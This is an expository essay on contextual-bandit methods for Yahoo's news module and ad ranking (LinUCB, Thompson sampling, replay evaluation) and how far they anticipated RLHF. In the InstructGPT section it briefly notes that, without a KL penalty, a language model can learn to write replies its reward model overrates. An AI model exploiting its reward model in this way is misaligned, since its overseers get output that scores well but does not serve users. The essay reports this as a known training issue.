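# Contextual bandits for news and advertising, and how far they anticipated RLHF

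## The two methods: learning from clicks and learning from raters

A contextual bandit is a learning problem in which a system observes a situation, picks one of several actions, and sees the reward for that action only. From about 2008, web companies used this approach to choose news stories and advertisements for individual visitors, counting a click as the reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models, the systems behind chat assistants. People judge samples of the model's writing, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model learns to write what the second model scores highly.

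RLHF reached the general public with ChatGPT in late 2022, more than a decade after web companies began learning from clicks. Both methods use people's reactions to a system's output to improve the system, and several papers on RLHF explicitly describe it as a contextual bandit problem. How far the older work anticipated RLHF depends on the details of each method.

### One visit to a news page

When someone opens the front page of a news site, the site has a few facts about the visitor, such as age group, location and some reading history. It also has a pool of current articles, each with its own features. Software picks one article for the top slot. The site records whether the visitor clicks on it, and the visit ends. No one can find out what the visitor would have done if shown a different article at that moment.

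*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) formalizes this scene as a protocol for Yahoo's front page. On visit $t$ the algorithm observes the user, the available articles and, for each article $a$, a list of numbers $x_{t,a}$ that summarizes the user and the article, called the context. The algorithm picks an article $a_t$, its action, and receives a reward $r_{t,a_t}$, which is 1 for a click and 0 for none. It then uses the one new record (context, action, reward) to update how it chooses before the next visit. A policy maps each context to an action, or to probabilities over actions, and the aim is to find a good one. Older papers call the actions "arms", after the levers of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", which also gave this family of problems its name.

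With rewards of 1 and 0, an article's expected reward is its click-through rate (CTR), the share of showings that end in a click. The context lets the algorithm apply what it learns about one visitor or article to others. Li and colleagues give the example of a teenage boy, who is more likely to read about iPods than about retirement plans. A news site needs this because editors constantly add and remove articles and many visitors have no history.

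Feedback is much richer in ordinary supervised learning. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) compares the news problem with labeling photographs of cats and dogs. Once an engineer has the true label for a photograph, they can score every guess the program might have made. A click on a politics article doesn't show whether the reader would have clicked on the sports article that the site left out. Agarwal and colleagues call this partial feedback.

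Researchers measure a bandit algorithm by its regret, the reward it missed by not always choosing best. Over $T$ visits, the definition that Li and colleagues use comes to

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_{t,a_t^*} - r_{t,a_t} \,\big]$$

Here $a_t^*$ is the article with the highest expected reward on visit $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance. If the best choices would bring 50 clicks in a thousand visits and the algorithm collects 42, its regret is 8. *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (Langford and Zhang, 2007) uses a milder standard, comparing the algorithm with the best single policy in a fixed set. This standard is often more sensible, because the rules a computer can feasibly search may not include one that picks the best article every time. On either definition, a good algorithm's regret per visit shrinks toward zero as visits accumulate.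 A site cannot calculate its regret from its own logs, though, because the first term depends on clicks that other articles would have received, which partial feedback does not reveal.

### How a click predictor entrenches past choices

An engineer new to the problem might instead train a standard click predictor on the logs, show each visitor the article with the highest predicted click rate, and retrain as new logs come in. Hsu's *Reducing contextual bandits to supervised learning* gives a small numerical example of how this goes wrong, with two contexts and two actions. Applied to a news page, the contexts are adult and teenage visitors, and the actions are showing a politics article or a sports article. The site starts by showing politics to adults and sports to teenagers. It has no data on the other two pairings, so the predictor defaults to 0.5 for each.

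| Visitor and article | Estimate after round 1 | Estimate after round 2 | True click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, politics | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Adult, sports | 0.5 (never shown) | 0.5 (never shown) | 1.0 |
| Teenager, politics | 0.5 (never shown) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Teenager, sports | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

After the first round politics looks best for both groups, so the site switches the teenagers to politics. Their true rate turns out to be 0.3, which is below the guess but still above 0.1. At this point the policy stops changing. Adults would click on the sports article every time, but its estimate of 0.5 stays below 0.7, so the site never shows it to them and no record ever arrives to correct the estimate. Each adult visit costs the site 0.3 clicks on average, for good. A million more visits would only sharpen the 0.7. (The rates are absurdly high for a real site, which makes no difference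 to the argument.)

A better predictor doesn't solve this problem by itself. *Exploration for Evaluation and Optimization* (Langford, 2017) gives a very similar example in which the model generalizes from three pairings with data to one without. It predicts 0.514 for a pairing whose true value is 1.0, so the site stays with the alternative at 0.8. The model also badly misjudges a pairing it has data for. Langford's point is that such errors are no substitute for deliberate exploration.

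Exploration means taking actions that do not currently look best in order to learn their value. The simplest scheme, epsilon-greedy, picks an article at random on a small fraction of visits and the apparent best on the rest. With a fraction of 5 percent and two articles, adults in Hsu's example would see the sports article on one visit in forty, and its appeal would soon become obvious. Teenagers would also see it on one visit in forty and lose 0.2 clicks each time, an average of 0.005 clicks per teenage visit. Less wasteful schemes, such as the LinUCB algorithm that Li and colleagues designed, favor articles whose estimates are still uncertain. Langford and Zhang instead give up efficiency for cleaner data. Their algorithm learns only from the random trials and ignores the rest of its log, which is biased toward the actions it already estimated to be best.

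The same trap occurs in deployed systems. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) describes a case from the image-sharing site's feature that suggests images related to the one a user is viewing. The feature's first learned ranking model raised users' propensity to save and click on suggestions by more than 30 percent. Months later the engineers trained a model with the same features on newer logs and could not beat the one already running. By then the logs covered only images that the running model had ranked highly. So the engineers set aside a small share of traffic for random images in random order, limited to a few queries per user because the results were worse to look at. Models trained on this much smaller sample did better than models trained on the ordinary logs. The engineers call their diagnosis a hypothesis and give no figure for the improvement, but an improvement is what we would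 expect if the diagnosis were right.

### Advertising

Langford and Zhang had advertising in mind when they defined the contextual bandit. The context is the web page and, if the site has one, the visitor's profile. The action is the advertisement, and the reward is the revenue from a click. *Learning to Interact* (Langford, 2013) describes a self-fulfilling prophecy in advertising, in which a high recommendation puts an ad in a prominent place, the placement brings clicks, and the clicks justify the recommendation.

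A reward based on revenue is a little more complicated than one based on clicks alone. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) explain in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* how Microsoft's search engine Bing handled it. Each advertiser bids the most it will pay for a click, a statistical model estimates the probability that a user will click on the ad in a given position, and the system ranks ads by bid times probability. Suppose one ad has a bid of $2.00 and a click probability of 1 percent, and a rival has a bid of $0.50 and a click probability of 3 percent. The scores are 2 cents and 1.5 cents per showing, so the first ad wins although users would click on the second three times as often. The winner then pays the smallest bid that would still have won, here $1.50, and only if a user clicks.

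A single ad placement therefore fits the bandit protocol well, but a system running for months fits it less well. Langford and Zhang treat each page visit as a random draw that the algorithm does not influence, and they allow one ad per page. Bottou and colleagues point out that a real system shows several ads at once, that advertisers revise their bids in response to results, and that users who see too many irrelevant ads learn to ignore them or switch to another search engine. In their view, bandit theory describes the problem of training a system on the results of its own choices under simplified assumptions, and neither bandit theory nor auction theory accounts for the whole system.

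### RLHF in the InstructGPT paper

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast quantity of text. This does not make it an assistant, because a model given a question about the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with nearly the same procedure, and the 2022 paper remains the reference case for RLHF in its plain form. Developers have since added a good deal to the procedure, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and Lambert now treats RLHF as one component of a longer training sequence.

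OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, selecting them with a screening test. They were raters, people paid to judge a model's output under written instructions. They began by writing good answers themselves. OpenAI then used ordinary supervised learning to train GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts.

Contractors then compared the model's replies to about 33,000 prompts, four-fifths of which came from OpenAI's customers and the rest from the contractors themselves. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine replies. A ranking of four replies contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so there were many times more comparisons than prompts. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a smaller language model that gives any prompt and reply a single score. The gap between two scores represents the odds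 that a rater would prefer one reply to the other. The comparisons were noisy, since contractors agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time and, to save money, most comparisons had only one judge.

The last step needed no new human judgments. The model wrote replies to about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored the replies, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the model toward higher-scoring ones. OpenAI added a KL penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of the demonstration-trained model. Without a restraint like this, a model can learn to write replies that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons on the improved model, but most of their comparison data came from models fine-tuned only on demonstrations.

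Raters preferred replies from the largest InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, which is the same size, about 85 percent of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of the 40 people who had. But a click on a news page comes from the reader for whom the site chose the article, whereas a rater must guess what a stranger wanted from the text of the prompt alone. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the rater's guess may differ from what the stranger wanted.

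### "The environment is a bandit environment"

Ouyang and colleagues use these words to describe the setting in which PPO trained the model. In reinforcement learning, the "environment" is whatever receives an action and returns a reward. In the general case, the action also changes what comes next. In Lambert's example, a thermostat turns on the heater, which warms the room and so changes the situation for the next decision. A good controller therefore has to look ahead. In InstructGPT's training, the environment supplies one random customer prompt, the model writes one reply, the reward model returns one score, and the episode ends. The reply has no effect on the next prompt. The prompt, reply and score correspond to the visitor, article and click on the news page.

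Other authors also describe RLHF as a contextual bandit problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same main title as Lambert's book, observes that many RLHF methods treat prompts as independent and so reduce the problem to a contextual bandit. *REBEL* (2024), which proposes an alternative to PPO, cites Langford and Zhang's paper for the formulation. In both settings, the simplification leaves out delayed effects. A model trained on isolated replies gets no credit for a clarifying question that would help three turns later, just as a page optimized for clicks per visit is not penalized when readers stop coming back.

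The match is looser in other respects. A news site gets one reaction from one visitor and cannot rerun the visit, while a reward model can score any number of replies to the same prompt. Partial feedback is therefore less of a problem in PPO training than on a web page, provided the scores are right. The problem returns when humans rank replies, because they can rank only the few they are shown. Rankings are also a different kind of feedback from clicks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) places them with "dueling bandits", a variant in which the learner tries at least two actions and finds out only which one did better.

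*REBEL* treats a whole reply as a single action, or arm, so the number of possible actions grows exponentially with the length of the reply. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ replies of 100 tokens. Epsilon-greedy exploration, which picks an action uniformly at random, would produce gibberish almost every time. One can instead treat each token as an action and the text so far as the situation, but this brings back the step-by-step structure that the bandit view removes. InstructGPT's training combines the two approaches, giving the reward once per reply but applying the KL penalty at every token.

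A shared mathematical form does not establish descent, either. Ouyang and colleagues trace their method to experiments with simulated robots, Atari games and text summarization, and their review of related work includes nothing on news pages or advertising. Any debt to the click-learning toolkit has to show in the parts, of which seven are worth comparing:

- exploration, which in InstructGPT meant sampling several replies to the same prompt;
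- evaluation, for which OpenAI paid for fresh ratings on prompts from customers outside the training data;
- the feedback loop from a model's output back into its training;
- the source of reward, a rater's ranking in place of a visitor's click;
- the reward model, which extends those rankings to replies that no human has read;
- anchored optimization, meaning improvement under a penalty for drift;
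- generated text, since a language model composes its action and a news page selects one from a pool.

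## How Yahoo's front page chose which article to show

The Today Module was the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page. It listed four articles and featured one of them with a large picture and a short summary. Editors kept a pool of current articles, 16 at a time in 2008 and about 20 in 2009, and replaced some of them every few hours. Originally the editors also picked the featured article, and everyone who visited at a given moment saw the same one. Yahoo then began using an algorithm to make that choice. The editors still controlled the pool and could overrule the algorithm, for instance to put breaking news on top immediately.

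*Online Models for Content Optimization* (2008), by Deepak Agarwal, Chen and colleagues at Yahoo, describes an early version of the system. They had first tried to predict clicks from old data, using an article's topic and the visitor's age, gender and location. This worked badly because two sports articles could have very different click rates, most articles lasted only six to eight hours, and an article's click rate changed with the time of day and fell as returning visitors saw it again. So the deployed system measured each article's popularity directly. It showed the articles in rotation to a small random sample of visits, called the "random bucket". Every five minutes a statistical model updated its estimate of each article's click rate, and the other visitors saw the article with the highest estimate.

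This is epsilon-greedy exploration. Even on a site as large as Yahoo's, each article got only 300 to 400 showings in the random bucket every five minutes. Yahoo kept its real click rates secret, but if an article's rate were 5 percent, 350 showings would bring 17 or 18 clicks, give or take four, which is too few to tell it from an article with a rate of 6 percent. The model therefore pooled several intervals, gave more weight to recent ones and corrected for the time of day.

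Yahoo tested the system on live visitors for a month, while a separate random group saw the editors' choices. The algorithms raised the CTR by 30 to 60 percent, mostly because more people clicked. In late 2009 Yahoo's chief executive, Carol Bartz, said that click rates in the module had more than doubled since the company paired its software with its editors (quoted in a lecture by Agarwal, 2011). Her figure came from a before-and-after comparison by the company, so the month-long test is better evidence.

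In the same test, two algorithms that personalized their choice by the visitor's age and gender did no better than the one that showed everyone the most popular article. Agarwal and colleagues attributed this to the pool of articles, which editors had chosen for broad appeal. When an article appealed especially to men, for example, there was usually another that both men and women clicked on more. The researchers calculated that even a perfect choice for each age and gender group would have raised the expected CTR by only about 1 percent.

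### How much a trial is worth

Epsilon-greedy spends its trials indiscriminately. An article with a million showings and a well-known click rate gets as many random trials as one that arrived a minute ago. Agarwal, Chen and Elango (2009), in *Explore/Exploit Schemes for Web Content Optimization*, proposed less wasteful schemes for the Yahoo module, and a tutorial by two of them, Agarwal and Chen (2010), in *Online Components*, sets out the reasoning in its simplest case. There are two articles and two time slots. The site knows article Q's click rate, $q$, and is unsure of article P's. If it gives P a fraction $x$ of the $N_0$ visits in the first slot, then the expected gain over showing only Q is

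$$\text{Gain}(x) = N_0\, x\,(\hat p_0 - q) + N_1\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat p_1 - q,\, 0)\big]$$

where $\hat p_0$ is the present estimate of P's rate, $\hat p_1$ is the estimate after the trial, and $N_1$ is the number of visits in the second slot. The first term is the price of the trial, usually a loss. The second cannot be negative, because the site will go back to Q if P disappoints.

Suppose Q's click rate is 5 percent and P's is estimated at 4 percent, with a one-in-ten chance that P's real rate is 8 percent. Showing P for a trial of 1,000 visits loses 10 clicks on average. If the trial reveals P's real rate and 100,000 visits remain, the chance of finding a better article adds an average of 300 clicks. If only 2,000 visits remain before both articles retire, it adds only 6, and the site should keep showing Q. Short article lifetimes therefore limit how much the site can gain from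 exploring, however uncertain its estimates are. With many articles and time slots, the exact calculation takes a great deal of computation, so Agarwal and Chen use approximations.

### Upper confidence bounds

A more efficient rule ranks articles by an optimistic estimate of their click rate instead of the average one. For each article, the algorithm adds a margin of error to the estimated click rate to get an upper confidence bound (UCB), then shows the article with the highest bound. An article can rank first because its estimated click rate is high or because the algorithm has little data on it. In the second case, showing the article produces data that shrinks the margin, and the article then stays first only if its estimated click rate is high enough.

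The best-known version, UCB1, gives article $i$ the score

$$\frac{c_i}{n_i} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $c_i$ is its number of clicks, $n_i$ its number of showings and $n$ the total number of showings for all articles. The regret of this rule grows only with the logarithm of the number of visits, which is the slowest growth possible. But Agarwal and colleagues tried adaptations of UCB1 on the Yahoo problem and found that they performed poorly. Agarwal and Chen report that such rules explore too much in practice, probably because their margins guard against the worst case. The formula bears this out. If article A has had 100 showings and article B has had 4, B's margin is about 1.52, although no click rate can exceed 1.

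### LinUCB, step by step

UCB1 also uses no information about the visitor. LinUCB, which Li and colleagues published in 2010, computes a margin of error for each combination of visitor and article. Its basic version assumes an article's click rate is a weighted sum of the visitor's features, with a separate set of weights for each article. For every article $a$, the algorithm stores a square matrix $A_a$, which summarizes the features of visitors who have seen the article, and a vector $b_a$, which summarizes the features of those who clicked. A new article starts with the identity matrix and a vector of zeros. When a visitor with features $x$ arrives, LinUCB takes four steps.

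1. It estimates each article's weights as $\hat\theta_a = A_a^{-1} b_a$ and predicts a click rate of $x^\top \hat\theta_a$. This is ridge regression, ordinary least squares with a pull toward zero that matters most when data are few.
2. It computes the width $\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}$, which is large if few similar visitors have seen the article.
3. It shows the article with the highest index, $x^\top \hat\theta_a + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}$, where $\alpha$ sets the amount of exploration.
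4. It records the reward $r$ by adding $x x^\top$ to $A_a$ and $r x$ to $b_a$ for the article it showed. The other articles' records stay as they were.

With a single feature that equals 1 for every user, each article's matrix is the number of times it was shown plus one, and its vector is the number of clicks. Suppose $\alpha = 1$, article A has 5 clicks from 100 showings, and article B has no clicks from 4 showings.

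$$\text{A: } \frac{5}{101} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{101}} = 0.149 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \frac{0}{5} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{5}} = 0.447$$

LinUCB shows B, even though nobody has clicked on it. If nobody ever does, B's index falls with each showing and drops below A's after the 45th, when B has had 41 more showings in a row. Epsilon-greedy with 10 percent random trials would need about 820 visits to show B 41 times, since B would get half of the trials. LinUCB then switches to A, but if A's next two showings get no clicks, A's index falls to 0.1471, just below B's 0.1474, and LinUCB shows B again.

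That is a lot of exploration for articles with click rates around 5 percent, and engineers tune $\alpha$ in practice. Li and colleagues give a formula for $\alpha$ that guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the true click rate lies within the margin if the linear model holds and the clicks are independent. For 95 percent confidence, $\alpha$ is about 2.4, which is even higher than in the example. They note that this value may be too cautious and that a tuned one may get more clicks.

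Features matter when visitors differ. Suppose there are two groups of readers, each with its own feature, and 1,000 readers in the first group have seen an article but none in the second have. The width is 0.03 for a reader in the first group and 1 for a reader in the second. LinUCB will therefore direct its trials of the article to the second group, where they are more informative.

The basic version learns about every article from scratch, which wastes what the site already knows about similar ones. So Li and colleagues added a hybrid version, with an expected click rate of

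$$\mathbb{E}[r] = z^\top \beta + x^\top \theta_a$$

Here $z$ describes the combination of visitor and article, and all articles share the weights $\beta$. If visitors of a certain type tend to click on sports stories, the shared weights raise the estimate for a new sports story before anyone has seen it. The article's own weights $\theta_a$ then adjust the estimate for how good that particular story is. The shared weights link the articles' margins of error, so the update takes more algebra, but the matrices stay the same size however many articles are added or removed.

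### The 2010 experiment

To test LinUCB, Li and colleagues used visits from May 2009 when Yahoo had picked the featured article at random from the pool. They tuned every algorithm on 4.7 million such visits from May 1, then ran each one once on about 36 million from May 3 to 9 (the paper's abstract gives over 33 million).

Yahoo held more than a thousand facts about each visitor, including gender, age group, location and which kinds of Yahoo content the visitor had used. Li and colleagues condensed these to six numerical features. They used older random traffic to fit a model of which visitors click on which kinds of article, and sorted visitors into five clusters with similar tastes. Five of the features measure how strongly the visitor belongs to each cluster, and the sixth is a constant. The hybrid version also used 36 shared features, each the product of one visitor feature and one of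 six article features made in the same way.

Each algorithm got two scores, to mimic how Yahoo would use it. In a "learning bucket", the algorithm explored according to its own rule. In a "deployment bucket", which would carry most of the traffic on a real site, visitors were shown the article with the highest current estimate. All scores are relative to choosing articles at random, so 1.5 means 50 percent more clicks. The columns for 1 percent of the data come from runs in which the algorithms could learn from only that share of the visits.

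| Algorithm | Deployment, all data | Learning, all data | Deployment, 1% of data | Learning, 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, no features | 1.596 | 1.326 | 1.234 | 1.139 |
| UCB, no features | 1.594 | 1.569 | 1.354 | 1.220 |
| Epsilon-greedy, separate weights | 1.769 | 1.309 | 1.262 | 1.183 |
| LinUCB, separate weights | 1.795 | 1.647 | 1.382 | 1.197 |
| Epsilon-greedy, hybrid | 1.739 | 1.521 | 1.342 | 1.200 |
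| LinUCB, hybrid | 1.730 | 1.663 | 1.482 | 1.446 |

In the paper, LinUCB got 12.5 percent more clicks than epsilon-greedy without features (1.795 against 1.596). Most of that gain came from using information about the visitor. Epsilon-greedy with the same features got 10.8 percent more clicks than the version without them, and LinUCB's more sophisticated exploration added about 1.5 percent to that. With tens of millions of visits and a small pool of articles, random trials are enough to find the good ones.

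Exploration made more difference when data were scarce. With 1 percent of the data, hybrid LinUCB beat the featureless epsilon-greedy by 20.1 percent, and it beat epsilon-greedy with the same hybrid features by about 10 percent. LinUCB also lost far fewer clicks while exploring. In the learning bucket with all the data, basic LinUCB scored 26 percent higher than epsilon-greedy with the same features, because it did not keep showing articles that earlier clicks had already shown to be poor.

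All these figures are offline estimates, made without showing visitors LinUCB's choices. Li and colleagues replayed the random log and counted only the visits on which the algorithm's choice matched the article Yahoo had shown. They ran each algorithm only once and reported no margins of error, so small gaps in the table mean little.

Personalization gained nothing in the live test of 2008, but the 2010 paper puts the gain from visitor features at around 10 percent on the same module. The 2010 paper's clusters came from a model of what people clicked on, which may separate tastes better than age and gender do, and the editors' pool of articles may have become more varied by then. But the 2008 result came from real visitors, and Yahoo had also tried location and behavior live without a significant improvement. I trust the 2010 paper's comparison of exploration methods more than its estimate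 of the gain from personalization.

### Thompson sampling

UCB methods such as LinUCB always make the same choice given the same data and the same visitor. A real site updates its models in batches, so until the next update every similar visitor gets the same article, even if it is a poor one. The 2010 experiment did not address this practical problem.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, avoids this by making the choice random. It keeps a probability distribution over each article's possible click rates. For each visit, it draws one rate per article from these distributions and shows the article with the highest draw. The chance that an article is shown therefore matches the probability, given the data so far, that it has the highest click rate.

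In the example with articles A and B, suppose all click rates are equally likely before any data arrive. After 5 clicks in 100 showings for A and none in 4 for B, Thompson sampling would show B on about 74 percent of visits. If B reached 45 showings without a click, its share would fall to about 10 percent. LinUCB would show B every time up to that point and then switch to A.

Chapelle and Li, who also worked at Yahoo, compared the methods in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* (2011). They first simulated a news site with ten articles, a million visits and occasional replacements. With immediate updates, UCB had a regret of 24,145 clicks and Thompson sampling 9,105. When updates came only every 1,000 visits, the figures rose to 226,220 and 59,256, making UCB's regret almost four times Thompson sampling's.

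Chapelle and Li's second test used display advertising, with real web pages, visitors and 66,373 ads. Several hundred ads were eligible on a typical visit. With so many options, the ads in a log of random choices would match a method's own choices too rarely to be useful, so Chapelle and Li simulated clicks with a model based on real ones. Each method started from scratch and updated hourly for four days. The table gives each method's regret at its best setting.

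| Method | Regret |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 3.72% |
| LinUCB | 4.14% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 4.98% |
| Always the highest estimate | 5.00% |
| Random ads | 31.95% |

Epsilon-greedy barely improved on having no exploration. When most ads are bad, showing a random one usually wastes the visit, and here the information gained hardly made up for that. Always choosing the ad with the highest estimate did surprisingly well, and Chapelle and Li suggest that this was because the constant change of pages and visitors varied the ads it chose. A changing stream of visitors makes Hsu's trap, in which a site never learns about its best article, less likely but still possible. Chapelle and Li's best version of Thompson sampling was also one they had adjusted to explore less than the theory prescribes.

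The third test again used Yahoo's front page, with 34 million random visits from June 2009 and the same kind of offline scoring as the 2010 experiment. UCB did well when updates came every 10 minutes but did markedly worse as the delay grew. With an hour between updates, Thompson sampling did significantly better than the other methods.

### Exploration in RLHF

These three strategies are still standard. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026) list random exploration, optimism of the UCB type and Thompson sampling among the main ways for a bandit to collect data in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*. Plain RLHF uses none of them. The replies that OpenAI's contractors ranked for InstructGPT differed because a language model draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this passive exploration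 in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Sampling from the language model avoids the gibberish that uniformly random actions would produce, but the randomness isn't tied to gaps in the reward model's training data. The model may phrase a greeting in a dozen ways that raters are already known to like, yet answer a delicate medical question the same way every time, even though no rater has compared that answer with another.

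An algorithm that explores on purpose needs an estimate of how uncertain the reward model is about each response, but an ordinary reward model gives only a single score. *RewardUQ* (2026), a study of reward models that also estimate their uncertainty, points out that the standard method neglects the uncertainty that comes from training on a limited sample of all possible text. The width of LinUCB's confidence interval measures this kind of uncertainty, and researchers have recently found several ways to estimate it for reward models.

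Zhang and colleagues use almost the same formula as LinUCB. They take the language model's internal numerical representation of each reply, compress it to 512 numbers, and subtract one reply's numbers from the other's. Writing $\psi$ for this difference, their exploration bonus is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1} \psi}$$

where the matrix $V$ adds up the products $\psi\psi^\top$ from past comparisons, as $A_a$ does for past visitors. The bonus is large for a pair that differs in a way earlier pairs did not. They cite the 2010 LinUCB paper among the confidence-based methods related to their design, so here at least the connection with Yahoo's front page is on record, though it comes years after RLHF took shape. There is a difference in use. LinUCB applies the bonus when it picks an article, whereas Zhang and colleagues add it to the training objective and still sample the replies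 at random.

They tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model over three rounds of training, with a reward model in place of human raters. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat replies, their model scored 41.6, compared with 36.1 for the same procedure without a bonus and 40.1 for the best rival exploration method. On MMLU, a test of knowledge, all the methods scored within a fraction of a point of each other. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) puts the optimism into the reward model instead. When the algorithm fits the reward model to the comparisons, it favors reward functions under which some policy would outperform the current one, and this steers exploration toward that policy.

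The largest reported gain comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) attached a hundred small networks to one reward model, each with different random starting values. The networks' predictions differ more where data are scarce. For each prompt, the language model generates 16 replies, and the algorithm selects for comparison the two on which the networks' predictions vary most.

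This rule distinguishes uncertainty about what raters prefer from disagreement among raters. If every network predicts that half of raters will prefer the first reply, the result of any one comparison is unpredictable, but the variance between the networks' predictions is zero, so the algorithm doesn't request a comparison. If half the networks predict 90 percent and the other half 10 percent, a comparison will show which half is wrong. In one example, the task was to say whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of replies was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

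With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. The two methods differed in more than exploration, however. Ordinary RLHF collected all its data from the starting model, while the new method updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 prompts, which helps a good deal by itself. A reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro made the choices in place of human raters, and the same model judged the final result. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons by extending fitted curves well beyond their data.

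Other results are less favorable to the bandit methods. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected replies from 30 open-weight models and tested different rules for choosing which two a large language model would judge. Two established algorithms for dueling bandits, one of them a form of Thompson sampling, produced worse training data than random pairs did. This is probably because both algorithms are guaranteed to have low regret. A double Thompson sampler makes two draws and picks the best reply under each, so it tends to compare two good replies, from which a model in training learns little. Melikidze and colleagues instead picked the best reply under one draw and the worst under the other. This version, and a UCB-type rule that also favors pairs with large gaps in quality, matched or beat the older ways of choosing pairs with as little as a sixth of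 the data.

On a news page every bad article costs a click, so a bandit algorithm has to ration its trials. A developer who pays raters loses nothing extra when they read a bad reply, and may even want them to. The measure of uncertainty carries over from Yahoo's problem to this one, but the compromise between learning and earning, which most bandit theory is about, largely does not. (It returns when the people comparing replies are users of the product.)

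It is also uncertain whether deliberate exploration is worth the trouble in most cases. Theorists have proved that under a KL penalty, sampling from the current best policy can be enough. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares uncertainty-based selection with random selection at equal budgets, as the model keeps training on comparisons of its own latest replies, and finds random selection hard to beat. One likely reason is that a strong model's own samples are already varied and relevant, so a selection rule has little to improve. At Yahoo, too, careful exploration added little when data were plentiful.

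## Estimating a new policy's value from old clicks

A news site can test a new algorithm by giving it a share of the live traffic. Such tests take engineering work, a poor algorithm annoys readers, and click rates vary so much over time that a test in May is hard to compare with one in June. Off-policy evaluation avoids a live test by estimating from the log of past visits how the new algorithm would have performed. It uses data collected under one policy, the logging policy, to evaluate another. Partial feedback makes this difficult, because the log holds no rewards for articles that visitors never saw.

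Engineers often predict the clicks missing from the log with a simulator, a model of visitors fitted to that log. But any error in the simulator carries over to the estimate of the new policy's value, and engineers can't tell from the estimate how large the error is.

### Replay

The 2010 LinUCB experiment used a log of past visits instead of a simulator. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2011) calls this method replay and works out when it is valid. Replay goes through the log one visit at a time, and the log must come from a period when the site picked articles uniformly at random.

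1. Give the algorithm the visitor's features and the articles that were available.
2. Let it choose an article.
3. If its choice matches the article that the visitor actually saw, keep the visit, count the click or non-click, and let the algorithm learn from it.
4. If not, discard the visit and leave the algorithm exactly as it was.

The estimate is the number of clicks per kept visit. It is unbiased because the site picked articles at random, regardless of the visitor or anything that happened before. If there are $K$ articles, the site's pick matches the algorithm's choice with probability $1/K$, whatever that choice is. Every visit therefore has the same chance of being kept, and the kept visits are a fair sample of all visits. Li and colleagues prove that any history of $T$ visits, choices and clicks is exactly as probable under replay as it would be live. The argument fails if editors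 picked the articles. If they featured sports on match days, for example, an algorithm that favors sports would keep mostly visits from match days, when more people want to read about sports.

The drawback is that replay keeps only one visit in $K$. With $K = 20$ articles, 40 million logged visits leave about 2 million. For a fixed policy with a click rate of 5 percent, the standard error is about 0.015 percentage points, so a site of Yahoo's size can discard the other visits and still get a precise estimate.

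A learning algorithm can be harder to evaluate than a fixed policy. Li and colleagues construct an algorithm that always shows either a perfect article or a worthless one, depending on a random feature of its first visitor. Its average click rate is 0.5, but a single replay gives either 0 or 1, however long the log. Ordinary algorithms give much more stable results. They replayed three of these 100 times each on random halves of a log of 4 million visits, and the standard deviation was 2.4 percent of the mean for epsilon-greedy and below 1.5 percent for UCB and LinUCB. In the 2010 experiment, LinUCB beat epsilon-greedy with the same features by a similar margin, about 1.5 percent, but that experiment's log was nine times as long, so its estimates were less noisy.

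The proof also assumes that visits are independent draws from one fixed population and that the pool of articles stays the same. Neither assumption holds on a front page, where articles come and go and the same people return several times a day, so a comparison with live traffic was worthwhile.

### Replay against live traffic

During the first ten days of November 2009, one group of Yahoo visitors saw random articles, which produced the log of about 40 million visits. Another group saw whichever article had the highest estimated click rate at the time. Li and colleagues replayed the second group's sequence of winning articles on the random log and compared the resulting click rates with the second group's actual ones. The two were very close, for individual articles with more than 20,000 live views and for each day as a whole. The error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, as the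 theory predicts.

This agreement depended on a correction for repeat visits. Someone who reloads the page while one article is ranked best sees it repeatedly and becomes less likely to click, whereas someone in the random group sees a different article each time. The researchers therefore counted consecutive views of the same article by the same person as one visit.

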